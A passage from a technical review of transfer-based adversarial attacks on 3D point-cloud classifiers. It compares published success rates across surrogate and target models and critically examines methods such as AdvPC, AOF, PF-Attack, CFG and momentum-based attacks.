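The other seven focus more on changes that should affect any model. AdvPC's clouds must still fool the surrogate after an autoencoder has cleaned them up, AOF changes the coarse shape, and PF-Attack splits the change into random parts. CFG disrupts the features the surrogate relies on most. ShapeAdv, MAT-Adv and CoSA (Tang and colleagues' own attack) alter a compressed description of the shape instead of moving points directly.

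The table below lists the success rates, in percent, with PointNet as the surrogate. In cells with two figures, the first is for ε = 0.18 and the second for ε = 0.45.

| Attack | DGCNN, ModelNet40 | PCT, ModelNet40 | PointMamba, ModelNet40 | DGCNN, ScanObjectNN (ε = 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 1.4 / 1.5 | 4.9 / 5.2 | 1.3 / 1.0 | 9.0 |
| KNN | 6.0 / 6.4 | 6.9 / 6.9 | 5.6 / 5.7 | 49.3 |
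| AdvPC | 22.4 / 22.6 | 16.3 / 16.2 | 29.0 / 28.9 | 36.4 |
| ShapeAdv | 23.5 / 26.2 | 21.7 / 22.1 | 19.1 / 19.3 | 20.4 |
| PF-Attack | 24.8 / 28.8 | 23.4 / 28.7 | 38.2 / 48.5 | 40.3 |
| AOF | 29.4 / 30.9 | 25.7 / 26.9 | 36.5 / 36.7 | 44.8 |
| MAT-Adv | 30.2 / 36.8 | 28.7 / 35.3 | 35.2 / 37.8 | 44.9 |
| CFG | 39.3 / 49.3 | 30.4 / 48.6 | 50.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 |
| CoSA | 55.1 / 58.1 | 48.8 / 54.2 | 62.7 / 65.6 | 66.2 |

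An attack's success on the surrogate is almost useless for predicting transfer. All of these attacks fooled PointNet, the surrogate, at least 90% of the time, but at the smaller budget their success rates on DGCNN ranged from 1.4% for 3D-Adv to 55.1% for CoSA.

Attacks with the same limit on how far points can move can still distort shapes by different amounts. Tang and colleagues found that 3D-Adv distorted the shapes least, so some of CoSA's lead over it may come from making larger changes. But CoSA distorted the shapes less than CFG and PF-Attack did, so larger changes can't explain its lead over those two.

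### Direction, architecture and dataset

The next table shows how CoSA's success at ε = 0.18 depends on the pair of models. In each cell, the first figure is for ModelNet40 and the second for ScanObjectNN.

| Surrogate | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT | PointMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | – | 55.1 / 66.2 | 48.8 / 73.6 | 62.7 / 63.6 |
| DGCNN | 39.7 / 64.1 | – | 45.7 / 77.7 | 73.4 / 67.9 |
| PCT | 35.5 / 54.3 | 58.6 / 72.2 | – | 74.3 / 72.3 |
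| PointMamba | 39.1 / 58.7 | 45.5 / 72.8 | 33.2 / 80.8 | – |

Swapping the surrogate and the target can more than halve the success rate. On ModelNet40, clouds made on PCT fooled PointMamba 74.3% of the time, while clouds made on PointMamba fooled PCT only 33.2% of the time. PointMamba, the newest of the four models, was the easiest to fool with clouds made on each of the other three. PointNet, the oldest, was the hardest to fool on average, perhaps because small movements of most points don't affect its output. The order was different on ScanObjectNN, where PCT was the easiest to fool.

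The ranking of the attacks also depends on the surrogate. CFG came second to CoSA when PointNet was the surrogate, but with PointMamba as the surrogate, CFG fooled the other three models only 10.4–12.5% of the time on ModelNet40. Even KNN did better on DGCNN, with 16.3%.

An attack can transfer at different rates to models with similar architectures. In *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced an attack called CFG and tested it on six newer models, with PointNet as the surrogate. At ε = 0.18, CFG fooled the two transformers, PCT and PT, 30.4% and 65.6% of the time. The highest rate was 68.1%, for PointConv, which uses convolutions. Pang and colleagues suggest that PointNet and PointConv may share more of their weak spots.

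Transfer rates can differ even between two versions of the same network, and which version is the better surrogate can depend on the attack. *AdvPC* (Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues, 2019) used two versions of PointNet++, one that groups points at a single radius and one that groups them at several. AdvPC clouds made on the several-radius version fooled the single-radius version 54.8% of the time, while those made on the single-radius version fooled the several-radius version 27.2% of the time. With CFG, the corresponding rates are 72.9% and 84.7%.

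Most attacks transfer better on ScanObjectNN than on ModelNet40. When attacks made for PointNet are tested on DGCNN, KNN's success rate rises the most, from 6.0% on ModelNet40 to 49.3% on ScanObjectNN, while ShapeAdv's falls slightly. Pang and colleagues saw the same general increase and attributed it to weak target models rather than better attacks. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025), which introduced MAT-Adv, adds that noisy, incomplete scans leave the classifier with smaller decision margins, so a weak perturbation is more often enough to fool it.

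Ordinary mistakes can't account for all of the increase. DGCNN misclassifies about 22% of the hardest ScanObjectNN scans without an attack. Even if KNN's 49.3% included all of these errors, the attack would still have changed the answer for about 35% of the scans that DGCNN classified correctly.

### Why a larger budget changes little

Raising ε from 0.18 to 0.45 lets each coordinate move 2.5 times as far, but it increased most attacks' success rates only modestly. With PointNet as the surrogate on ModelNet40, seven of the nine attacks gained less than seven percentage points on every target, and AdvPC's rates changed by at most 0.2 points. PF-Attack and CFG gained more, with CFG's success rate on PCT rising from 30.4% to 48.6%.

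The likely reason is that most attacks never use the extra room that a looser limit on movement allows. The limit matters only if points reach it, and an attack that also penalises distortion may stop well before that. In Hamdi and colleagues' tests, the success rate of AdvPC attacks transferred from PointNet to DGCNN even fell slightly when the limit was loosened, from 22.4% to 20.4%.

When MAT-Adv's designers raised the limit ε to 0.45, they also cut the weight on the distortion penalty to a tenth of its previous value. The attack's success rate when transferred from DGCNN to PointNet then rose from 24.1% to 75.2% on ModelNet10, a ten-class version of the dataset. In Tang and colleagues' tests on ModelNet40, the success rate for the same transfer rose only from 27.8% to 37.6%. The datasets differ, but the looser penalty probably accounts for much of the larger rise. ε alone is therefore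 a poor guide to how strong an attack was, and a table that reports it without the measured distortion doesn't show how much distortion accompanied each success rate.

### Why one paper gives 1.4% and another 6.8%

*Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) lists a 6.8% success rate for 3D-Adv when point clouds made to fool PointNet are tested on DGCNN, using ModelNet40 at ε = 0.18. But Tang and colleagues list 1.4% for the same attack, models, dataset and ε.

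Nampoothiry and colleagues took their 6.8% figure for 3D-Adv from the paper that introduced PF-Attack instead of running 3D-Adv for their comparison. The same figure already appears in Hamdi and colleagues' 2019 results. Hamdi and colleagues attacked 250 clouds, 25 from each of ten classes, so 6.8% is 17 clouds.

They also counted every attacked cloud that the target got wrong, including any it would have got wrong anyway. Their DGCNN was 93.7% accurate on unaltered clouds, so it got 6.3% wrong before any attack. 3D-Adv's rate of 6.8% is therefore almost entirely ordinary error, and KNN's rate of 6.0% is below the ordinary error rate.

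Tang and colleagues' 1.4% probably excludes clouds that DGCNN already misclassified. The MAT-Adv paper explicitly excludes them, and its figures for 3D-Adv from PointNet to DGCNN are similar, at 1.3% on ShapeNet Part and 1.4% on ModelNet10.

If e is the target's error rate on unaltered clouds, and those clouds stay misclassified after the attack, the two ways of counting are related by

$$A_{\text{all}} = e + (1-e)\,A_{\text{correct}}$$

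where $A_{\text{all}}$ counts every cloud and $A_{\text{correct}}$ counts only those the target first classified correctly. With e = 6.3%, a rate of 1.4% becomes 7.6%, which is close to Hamdi and colleagues' 6.8%. The match is only approximate. No whole number of clouds out of 250 gives 93.7%, so that accuracy probably comes from the full test set, and with 250 clouds the sampling error on 6.8% is about three percentage points either way.

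Normalisation is a less likely explanation. Scaling the clouds differently would change what ε = 0.18 means, but 3D-Adv's rate hardly changes with ε. When ε is two and a half times as large, the rate rises only from 1.4% to 1.5% in Tang and colleagues' table and from 6.8% to 8.0% in Hamdi and colleagues'. Differences in training could account for a point or two. Hamdi and colleagues' PointNet was 92.8% accurate, for example, compared with 89.2% for the original. But the way of counting is enough to explain the gap by itself.

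Counting clouds that the model misclassified even before the attack raises the success rate most for weak attacks. Tang and colleagues excluded these clouds, and including them would raise CoSA's rate from 55.1% to 57.9%. Hamdi and colleagues included them, and excluding them would lower AdvPC's rate from 22.4% to about 17%.

Some tables probably mix the two counting rules. Pang and colleagues took their figures for 3D-Adv, KNN, AdvPC and PF-Attack from the PF-Attack paper. The figures for the first three match those of Hamdi and colleagues, who counted all errors, including ordinary ones. But in Pang and colleagues' own runs, a plain attack without their critical-feature term fooled DGCNN only 0.2% of the time, and a rate that low would be unlikely if they had counted ordinary errors. CFG's lead over the older attacks is therefore probably larger than it looks.

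Tang and colleagues' DGCNN figures for KNN, PF-Attack and CFG are identical to Pang and colleagues' at both budgets, which suggests that Tang's group reused them. If so, Tang's table compares a 3D-Adv rate that excludes ordinary errors with a KNN rate that includes them. In that table, KNN appears to transfer four times as well as 3D-Adv, but 3D-Adv did slightly better in Hamdi and colleagues' tests, which counted both attacks the same way.

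The symbol ε doesn't always mean the same thing either. Most of these papers limit the change in each coordinate, but Nampoothiry and colleagues limit the straight-line distance, which rules out longer moves along a diagonal. Their attack, Topo-ADV, changes features such as loops and cavities in the shape. The point clouds it made for PointNet fooled DGCNN 22.9% of the time, about the same rate as AdvPC and PF-Attack but under a tighter limit.

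The scale of the clouds can be unclear too. Huang and colleagues write that they scaled their clouds to a unit cube, following PointNet, but PointNet uses a sphere of radius 1. A given ε would be about twice as large relative to the object in a cube with sides of length 1 as in that sphere.

### Three explanations for weak transfer

The most common explanation for weak transfer is that attacks overfit to the surrogate model. An attack optimised only to fool the surrogate can exploit quirks of that model's particular weights. Pang and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both give this explanation. The early PointNet results fit it well, since nearly all the shifted clouds failed when only the model's starting weights were changed.

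Pang and colleagues tested their attack with and without a term that targets critical features. With the classification loss alone, it fooled PointNet 100% of the time and DGCNN 0.2% of the time. Adding the term raised success on DGCNN to 37.5% and left success on PointNet at 100%. Many changes to a point cloud evidently fool PointNet equally well, and optimising the classification loss alone does not favour those that also fool DGCNN.

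A second explanation is that two models can use similar features but place the decision boundary between "chair" and "toilet" slightly differently, so a cloud just past one model's boundary may not cross the other's. If this were the only cause, moving the cloud further in the same direction would make it fool both models. The higher transfer rates on ScanObjectNN, where margins are smaller, and MAT-Adv's gains under a looser distortion penalty both fit this explanation.

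The direction of the change to a point cloud matters as well as its size. Hamdi and colleagues ran 3D-Adv with a large confidence margin, which makes the attack keep going after the label has changed. It still hardly transferred from PointNet to DGCNN, but it did better from DGCNN to the single-radius PointNet++, with a transfer rate of 31.2%.

The third explanation is that the networks extract features differently. Huang and colleagues attribute the small overlap between different models' gradients to this. The explanation is plausible, but researchers have used the same design feature of one network, DGCNN, to explain opposite results. Hamdi and colleagues found DGCNN the hardest network to attack and suggested that its changing neighbour links keep altering the gradient. Zhao and colleagues found it easier to attack than PointNet in most of their gradient-based tests and suggested that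 its neighbour search spreads the disturbance through the network.

Xiang and colleagues' first table is still one of the better ways to separate these explanations, because its targets include both the same architecture and different ones. For shifted points, the transfer rate was only 5.5% even on another PointNet, so different weights alone stopped most attacks, and a different architecture could add little. For clusters, the rate fell from 48.3% on another PointNet to 16.9% on DGCNN, so architecture made a large difference. Repeating this comparison with CFG and CoSA at equal distortion would be useful.

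### The same points matter, but they move in different directions

Huang and colleagues found that models differ much less in which points are sensitive than in how an attack should move them. They ranked the points in each ModelNet40 cloud by how fast the loss changes when a point slides along the surface, then compared the top 30% for PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and CurveNet, a network that follows curves through the cloud. On average, two models shared 75.8% of these points, compared with the 30% expected by chance.

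For sets of three models, Huang and colleagues report an overlap of 40.3%, against 9% expected by chance. This is hard to reconcile with the 75.8% overlap they report for pairs. If two other models each share 75.8% of PointNet's sensitive points, together they can miss at most 48.4%, so all three should share at least 51.6%. The same reasoning applies to averages over the four models. Either one figure is wrong or they calculated the two differently. If the figure for three models is right, the average for pairs can't be higher than about 70%, which is still far above chance.

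They also say that the raw gradients of different models overlap little, but they give no percentage. Their evidence is indirect and comes from an attack that gained only a little from using a surrogate's raw gradient to guide its queries.

The two findings are compatible because the sensitivity score has no direction. Suppose the gradient at a point, measured along the surface, is (0.6, 0.8) on the surrogate and (−0.6, −0.8) on the target. The score is the length of this vector, which is 1 for both models, so the point ranks equally high on both. But moving the point in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss lowers the target's, so a transfer attack, which uses the surrogate's direction, moves this point the wrong way. An attacker who can query the target needs only the ranking from the surrogate, because they can try both directions and keep the one that works.

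Raw gradients can also point off the surface, and the sensitivity score leaves out that off-surface component. Some of the disagreement between models may come from this component.

Pang and colleagues observed something similar in saliency maps, which score how much each point contributes to recognition. They marked the 200 highest-scoring points for several models and saw the same regions each time, such as the nose, wings and tail of an aeroplane. CFG relies on this agreement. Its poor results with PointMamba as the surrogate suggest that models don't always agree on these regions, or at least that CFG can't exploit the agreement on every architecture.

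An attack may not transfer between two models even if they agree on which points are important. Huang and colleagues' comparison included both PointNet and DGCNN, but 3D-Adv, which uses PointNet's gradients directly, fools DGCNN only 1.4% of the time.

### Comparing transfer rates with images

Xiang and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples transfer less well between point-cloud models than between image models. Pang and colleagues agree, and attribute this to the irregular, unordered structure of point clouds. Comparing success rates directly can't establish whether transfer is weaker, because the limits on how much an attack may change its input are in different units. Image researchers often let each pixel change by 16 out of 255 brightness levels, about 6% of the range. Coordinate limits of 0.18 and 0.45 are 9% and 22.5% of the diameter of a sphere of radius 1, but these percentages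 can't be compared with the 6% for images as measures of visible damage.

The datasets also differ in size. Many image tests use ImageNet models with 1,000 classes, trained on over a million photographs, while ModelNet40 has 40 classes and 9,843 training shapes. Models trained on far more data may make more similar predictions, which would help attacks transfer between them whether the inputs were images or point clouds.

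Images and point clouds are easier to compare when the attack method is the same. 3D-Adv applies an image optimisation attack to point coordinates, and it hardly transfers from PointNet once ordinary errors are excluded. For this attack, the evidence supports the claim that 2D methods transfer poorly in 3D. The lack of order among points probably doesn't explain the failure, since PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN are all built to ignore point order. Differences between architectures can't explain why clouds with shifted points also failed to fool a second PointNet. An image attack that stopped just past the surrogate's decision boundary would probably transfer poorly too.

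## Improving transfer by changing the surrogate optimisation

An attacker with only one surrogate can still choose how to optimise the attack on it. Image researchers developed several ways to stop an attack from overfitting to its surrogate, and most 3D attacks designed for transfer adapt one of them.

### What the image methods are meant to prevent

To avoid overfitting, an attack should aim to fool many models at once. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, write this goal as

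$$\max_{x^{adv}}\; \mathbb{E}_{f\in V}\big[J(f(x^{adv}),\,y)\big]$$

where J is the loss and V is the set of models that might be the target. The attacker has no access to V, so each method puts something else in its place.

In an ensemble attack, the attacker averages the loss over several surrogates at each step, so a change that exploits only one model's quirks gains little. Each step requires a gradient calculation for every surrogate, and the method helps less if the surrogates resemble each other more than they resemble the target.

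Random input transformations need only one surrogate. DIM, a well-known image method, randomly resizes the picture and pads it to a fixed size before computing each gradient, so the attack can't rely on exact pixel alignment. Applying a transformation T before the surrogate f gives a slightly different model, f(T(x)), so random transformations act as an ensemble that takes little extra compute.

Dong and colleagues introduced momentum to image attacks in 2018. With momentum, each step follows an accumulated sum of the gradients so far instead of only the newest one. This should keep the attack from getting stuck at a local maximum of the surrogate's loss, where every small step lowers the loss even though a higher value exists further away.

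### Momentum on point clouds

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, tried momentum on three point-cloud networks. Their plain attack moves the cloud X a fixed distance α at each step, in the direction that most lowers the true class's score s. The momentum version keeps a running total g:

$$g_{n+1} = \mu\, g_n + \frac{\nabla_X s(X_n)}{\|\nabla_X s(X_n)\|_2}, \qquad X_{n+1} = X_n - \alpha\, g_{n+1}$$

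with μ = 1. Both versions had the same limit, an unsquared Chamfer distance of 0.03. The table shows the percentage of the target's correct answers that each attack destroyed, worked out from the accuracies before and after.

| Surrogate → target | Plain attack | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet → PointNet++ | 0.4 | 93.2 |
| PointNet → DGCNN | 1.8 | 94.7 |
| PointNet++ → PointNet | 7.6 | 97.5 |
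| PointNet++ → DGCNN | 3.4 | 97.0 |
| DGCNN → PointNet | 5.5 | 88.8 |
| DGCNN → PointNet++ | 1.3 | 72.3 |

If these figures are right, a one-line change from 2019 makes attacks transfer from PointNet to DGCNN far better than any of the nine attacks that Tang and colleagues compared in 2026, the best of which reached 58.1%. There are reasons to doubt that momentum alone explains the difference.

The two experiments didn't use the same clouds or the same models. Before the attack, PointNet++ classified 94.6% of the clouds correctly in the plain test with PointNet as the surrogate, but only 80.3% in the momentum test. The momentum samples may also have been small. All four accuracies with DGCNN as the surrogate correspond to whole numbers of clouds out of 198, while the full test set has 2,468.

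The running total also makes the steps longer. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way and μ = 1, the nth step has length nα, so ten steps cover 55α instead of 10α. The momentum attack could therefore have gone well past the surrogate's decision boundary while the plain attack stopped just beyond it. Both attacks had the same Chamfer limit, but one may have used more of it. Image attacks usually take the sign of the running total, which keeps the step size fixed. Repeating the comparison with a fixed step size and equal measured distortion would show how much of the gain comes from steadier gradients.

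### Random scaling, shearing and noise

Zhang and colleagues expected random transformations to help too. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Improving transferability of 3D adversarial attacks with scale and shear transformations*, tested this with an attack called Scale and Shear. At each step, it transforms the cloud with probability $p_a$, either stretching each axis by its own random factor or slanting the shape, and then computes the gradient on the result. Added to 3D-Adv, the loss becomes

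$$\ell_{adv}(T(X')) + \|X' - X\|_2^2$$

The distortion penalty still compares the untransformed clouds, so the random stretching does not increase it. To choose the ranges, the researchers transformed 500 test clouds and gave them to four networks. Accuracy hardly changed as long as the stretching factors stayed between 0.5 and 1.5 and the shear coefficients stayed below 0.15.

The paper reports that the method improves transfer by more than 3.6 times. Setting $p_a = 0$ recovers the original attack, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the transformations. But the ratio is hard to interpret without the original attack's success rate. If 3D-Adv fooled DGCNN 1.4% of the time, a 3.6-fold increase would raise that to only about 5%.

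A badly chosen transformation can make an attack fail even on the surrogate. In the 2019 momentum paper, Zhang and colleagues also averaged the gradient over 100 randomly altered copies of the cloud at each step, with a Chamfer distance limit of 0.05. The plain attack cut PointNet's accuracy from 89.2% to 9.3%. Averaging over copies with Gaussian noise left accuracy at 66.1%, and averaging over random subsets of the points left it at 87.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gradients from different subsets vary too much to give a useful average.

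Guo and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of images and point clouds, because they ran the same attack, OPS, on both. At each step, OPS creates 25 variants of the input by adding random noise and applying a random transformation, then averages the gradients over the variants and the original. It then applies momentum and takes a sign step. The transformations for images include resizing the image and scaling its pixel values, while those for point clouds are mainly rigid movements such as rotations.

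On ImageNet, with pixel changes limited to 16 out of 255 brightness levels, OPS examples made on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, fooled the transformer ViT 58.7% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the best of eight recent image attacks. The next table gives success rates in percent on ModelNet40 with PointNet as the surrogate. Its second column shows how much of the allowed movement each attack used.

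| Attack | Movement used | DGCNN | Point Transformer | Point Transformer V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPC | 0.06 | 19.7 | 15.8 | 36.6 |
| AOF | 0.09 | 41.9 | 28.6 | 60.9 |
| PF-Attack | 0.16 | 38.1 | 34.2 | 57.6 |
| OPS, ε = 0.06 | 0.06 | 50.0 | 38.2 | 67.3 |
| OPS, ε = 0.18 | 0.18 | 97.1 | 91.6 | 97.5 |

So the general image approach also works on point clouds when the transformations suit the data. At ε = 0.18, OPS also did far better than CoSA, which restricts its changes to a compact subspace of shapes. CoSA fooled DGCNN 55.1% of the time in Tang and colleagues' tests.

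Guo and colleagues give the last row only for reference, because the older attacks don't use their full allowance. OPS has no distortion penalty, so it can push every coordinate to the limit. A point that moves 0.18 along all three axes travels 0.31, about three times the spacing between 1,024 points on a sphere of radius 1. Random noise of that size might also fool many of these networks, so it would have been a useful control. Even at 0.06, the attacks may have distorted the shapes by different amounts.

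Guo and colleagues also found that taking more random samples improved transfer up to a plateau, which supports their view that variants of the surrogate stand in for other models. On point clouds, extra noise samples helped more than extra transformations, probably because rotating or shifting a cloud produces rather similar variants. The exception was Point-PN, a lightweight network with few learned parameters, which was harder to fool with more samples.

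Some image transformations are harder to adapt to point clouds. Admix, for example, blends the current adversarial image with images from other classes, but adding the coordinates of two point clouds would pair unrelated points and deform the shape. *Improving the Transferability of 3D Point Cloud Attack via Spectral-aware Admix* (2024) therefore blends the clouds' graph spectra, which describe each shape as a list of components ordered from coarse to fine.

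### Learned distortions and movement along normals

Image attackers usually fix the strength of their transformations in advance. Liu and Hu (2021), in *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, argue that the resulting adversarial examples may fail under distortions that weren't used to optimise them. Their attack, ITA, learns which distortions most weaken its adversarial examples and optimises the examples to remain effective under them.

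ITA trains a small network T, made of linear layers, to undo the attack. It alternates between two tasks. With T fixed, it looks for an adversarial cloud P′ that fools the surrogate both directly and after T has distorted it. With P′ fixed, it trains T so that the surrogate recognises the distorted P′ as the original object. T must also leave the clean cloud recognisable and stay close to its input in Chamfer distance. After ten rounds, T had become a mixture of shifts, rotations and shears. The attacker then freezes it and solves

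$$\min_{\Delta}\; L_{mis}\big(f(T(P')),\,y'\big) + \lambda_1 H(P',P) + \lambda_2 C(P',P), \qquad P' = P + \Delta\, U, \quad |\Delta_i| < B$$

Here y′ is the wrong class the attacker wants, and H and C are the Hausdorff and Chamfer distances. U contains each point's normal, the direction at right angles to the surface. Each point can move only along its normal, so the attack searches over one number per point instead of three. The limit B is 0.02, a ninth of the usual 0.18.

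Liu and Hu compared the learned distortions with random ones, keeping the rest of the attack the same. The table shows the transfer rates from PointNet, in percent.

| Distortions during the attack | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Random, same for the whole cloud | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| Random, different for each point | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| Learned | 54.6 | 42.2 |

This is one of the better-controlled tests of an image method in 3D. Random distortions alone gave more than half of the total gain on DGCNN. Learned distortions clearly added to it, but this may be only because T distorts the clouds more strongly than the random transformations do. Comparing the two at equal strength would show whether learning the worst distortion matters in itself.

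Movement along the normals contributed much less to transfer than T did. When Liu and Hu added T to other attacks, even FGSM reached 34.5% on DGCNN, and GeoA³ reached 40.8%, close to ITA's 42.2%. In their results, preserving the surface mainly makes the changes harder to see, although they argue that it helps an attack transfer.

### A cleaned-up copy that must also be adversarial

AdvPC and AOF use nearly the same loss:

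$$L = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(X') + \gamma\,\ell(R(X'))$$

The function ℓ falls as the surrogate's error grows, and R produces a cleaned-up copy of the adversarial cloud. The surrogate must misclassify both versions, so a perturbation that R removes reduces only part of the loss. Both attacks set γ = 0.25.

In AdvPC, R is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a cloud into a short code and rebuilds it. Hamdi and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary ModelNet40 shapes, so its output tends to look like a natural object. The idea comes from image attacks that train a generator network to produce perturbations, but AdvPC still optimises each cloud separately. With PointNet++ (the version that groups points at several radii) as the surrogate and ε = 0.18, AdvPC fooled DGCNN 39.6% of the time, compared with 11.2% for 3D-Adv.

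Hamdi and colleagues varied γ from 0, which removes the autoencoder term, to 1. Adding the term improved transfer but slightly weakened the attack on the surrogate. They attribute this to the attack depending more on the data and less on the surrogate. Consistent with this explanation, an attacked toilet looked like a chair after the autoencoder rebuilt it, which suggests that the attack had pushed the cloud towards another natural shape.

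But another of their tests suggests that AdvPC partly overfits to its autoencoder. They passed adversarial clouds made to fool DGCNN through a newly trained autoencoder, then classified them with DGCNN. AdvPC's success rate fell from 94.8% to 17.2%, and DGCNN misclassifies 6.3% of clouds even without an attack. If the perturbations had turned the clouds into natural-looking shapes of another class, more of them should still have fooled DGCNN.

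AOF replaces the autoencoder with a filter that keeps only the coarse shape. Image researchers had already studied which spatial frequencies networks rely on, but the usual way to separate them needs a grid of pixels. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting 3D Adversarial Attacks with Attacking On Frequency*, use a graph Fourier transform instead. They link each point to its nearest neighbours, with closer pairs getting larger weights, and put the weights in a matrix A. If D is the diagonal matrix of each point's total weight, the graph Laplacian is

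$$L_G = D - A = V \Lambda V^{T}$$

The columns of V are patterns across the cloud, sorted from smooth to rapidly varying. Projecting the coordinates onto the first m columns gives the low-frequency part, $X_{low} = V_m V_m^{T} X$.

In the simplest example, two linked points have x-coordinates 0 and 1. The smooth pattern gives both points the same value, their average, so the low-frequency part is (0.5, 0.5). The high-frequency part is (−0.5, 0.5), each point's difference from that average. AOF uses the gradient to update only the low-frequency part of the perturbation, so neighbouring points tend to move together and the shape bends instead of producing outliers.

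Liu and colleagues assume that all classifiers rely on coarse shape, while fine detail is more specific to each model. They tested the first part by classifying training-set clouds with the high frequencies removed. With 100 components kept, PointNet's accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 96.5%, but DGCNN's fell from 100% to 88.5%, and to 76.3% with 50 components. The assumption therefore fits PointNet better than DGCNN. The test also doesn't show that perturbing the coarse shape makes an attack transfer.

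In Guo and colleagues' comparison, AOF fooled DGCNN 41.9% of the time and AdvPC 19.7%, but AOF also moved the points further, by 0.09 instead of 0.06. Some of the improvement may come from that extra movement.

### Splitting the perturbation in two

PF-Attack is based on the observation that a random part of a successful perturbation often still fools the model. In *Generating Transferable 3D Adversarial Point Cloud via Random Perturbation Factorization*, He, Liu and colleagues took 250 clouds that GeoA³ had altered to fool PointNet and split each perturbation in two, randomly assigning each coordinate's change to one part or the other with equal probability. At ε = 0.18, either part alone still fooled PointNet about 84% of the time.

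They reasoned that a perturbation must take the cloud well past the decision boundary if half of it is enough. Such a cloud should be more likely to fool another model with a slightly different boundary. PF-Attack therefore draws a new random mask Γ at each step and adds this term to the loss:

$$\ell_{pf} = v(\Gamma \odot \Delta) + v\big((1-\Gamma)\odot\Delta\big) + v(\Delta)$$

The term v is the squared gap between the probability of the true class and that of the most likely wrong class. The objective as printed minimises v, which would close the gap and pull the cloud back towards the boundary. That contradicts the stated aim, so the sign is probably a misprint.

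He and colleagues compare using many random splits to bagging, an ensemble method that trains models on random samples of the data. Their method does not depend on the input being a point cloud, and the same masks could split changes to pixels.

With PointNet as the surrogate and ε = 0.18, PF-Attack fooled the single-radius PointNet++ 61.5% of the time, compared with 27.6% for AdvPC. On DGCNN, PF-Attack did only slightly better than AdvPC, at 24.8% compared with 22.4%.

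Removing $\ell_{pf}$ cut success on DGCNN from 25.6% to 3.8%, but this doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because it also removes the margin term v(Δ) for the whole perturbation. A cleaner test varied the probability that a coordinate goes to the first part. Transfer was worse at 0 and 1, where one part gets every coordinate, than at any value tested in between, so splitting seems to help. Using three or four parts instead of two reduced success on PointNet++ from 61.5% to 51.1% and 50.2%, respectively.

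He and colleagues also added the splitting term to older attacks. On DGCNN, it raised KNN's success rate from 6.0% to 27.8% but barely changed 3D-Adv's, which went from 6.8% to 6.5%. They suggest that 3D-Adv's clouds stay too close to PointNet's decision boundary for splitting to help. *Generating Transferable Traffic Object Adversarial 3D Point Clouds via Momentum-based Decompose Perturbation* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combines momentum with decomposed perturbations for traffic objects.

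### Critical Feature Guidance

The attacks above optimise a perturbation against the surrogate's final output. CFG, by Pang and colleagues, also attacks features inside the network. They argue that an attack on the output layer can leave much of the original object's high-level information intact, so another model still classifies it correctly. Their method builds on image attacks that disrupt intermediate features, including one from 2021 that weights the features by importance.

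To measure importance, CFG runs the cloud through the surrogate and backpropagates from the output to a chosen middle layer k. This gives a gradient $G_j$ for each feature, which shows how strongly the surrogate's decision depends on it. CFG then multiplies each feature of the adversarial cloud by its gradient. Pang and colleagues write this as an element-by-element product, and summing the entries gives a single loss:

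$$L_{CFG}(x^{adv}) = \sum_j G_j\, A_{k,j}(x^{adv})$$

where $A_{k,j}$ is feature j at layer k. Suppose there are three features, 5, 4 and 3, and the gradients of the true class's score are 0.6, 0 and −0.2. The loss is 3 + 0 − 0.6 = 2.4. Lowering the first feature by 2 reduces the loss to 1.2, while lowering the second does nothing. Raising the third by 2 reduces it to 2.0, because that feature counts against the true class. The attack therefore concentrates on the features that matter most to the decision.

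The full objective is

$$\min_{x^{adv}}\; -L_{cls} + \alpha L_{CFG} + \beta L_{CD} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

with α = 0.8 and β = 10. The first term rewards misclassification, and $L_{CD}$ is the Chamfer distance from the original. CFG takes 200 gradient steps. After each one, it keeps only the movement along each point's normal, as PF-Attack does, and applies the limit ε.

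It matters when the attacker computes G. Let s be the score of the true class. If G came from the current adversarial cloud at every step, and all information passed through layer k, the chain rule would give

$$\sum_j \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{k,j}}\, \nabla_x A_{k,j} = \nabla_x s$$

The feature term would then push the points in the same direction as an ordinary attack on the score, whichever layer the attacker chose. Pang and colleagues describe assessing the features first and then destroying the important ones, which suggests that they compute G once, from the clean cloud. With the weights fixed, the attack keeps damaging the features that originally identified the object, even after the surrogate has started to rely on others. This may be why CFG depends less on the surrogate.

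The feature term accounts for most of CFG's transfer to DGCNN and both versions of PointNet++. The table gives success rates in percent with PointNet as the surrogate and ε = 0.18.

| Terms in the loss | PointNet++, several radii | PointNet++, single radius | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 13.2 | 14.9 | 0.2 |
| Classification and Chamfer | 11.6 | 15.8 | 2.4 |
| Classification and features | 72.8 | 81.6 | 37.5 |
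| All three | 72.6 | 80.6 | 39.3 |

The Chamfer term hardly affects transfer, but it reduces the Chamfer distance by a fifth and the Hausdorff distance by a tenth.

These results don't show that weighting the features by importance causes the gain, because disrupting every feature in the same layer equally might transfer just as well. Pang and colleagues didn't include a control to test this, such as setting all the weights to the same size or shuffling them among the features.

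Their test of different layers gives some indirect support. With DGCNN as the surrogate, attacking the second convolutional layer transferred better than attacking the first, third or fourth. Pang and colleagues explain that the first layer hasn't yet learned the important features, while the later ones are too specific to DGCNN. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one surrogate. It also means the attacker has to choose a good layer for each new architecture, which may partly explain why CFG transferred so poorly from PointMamba in Tang and colleagues' tests.

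Changing α between 0.2 and 1 made little difference. Pang and colleagues compare α to a step size, which matters less when the attack takes many steps. Alternatively, the feature term may be so much larger than the classification term that it dominates even at α = 0.2.

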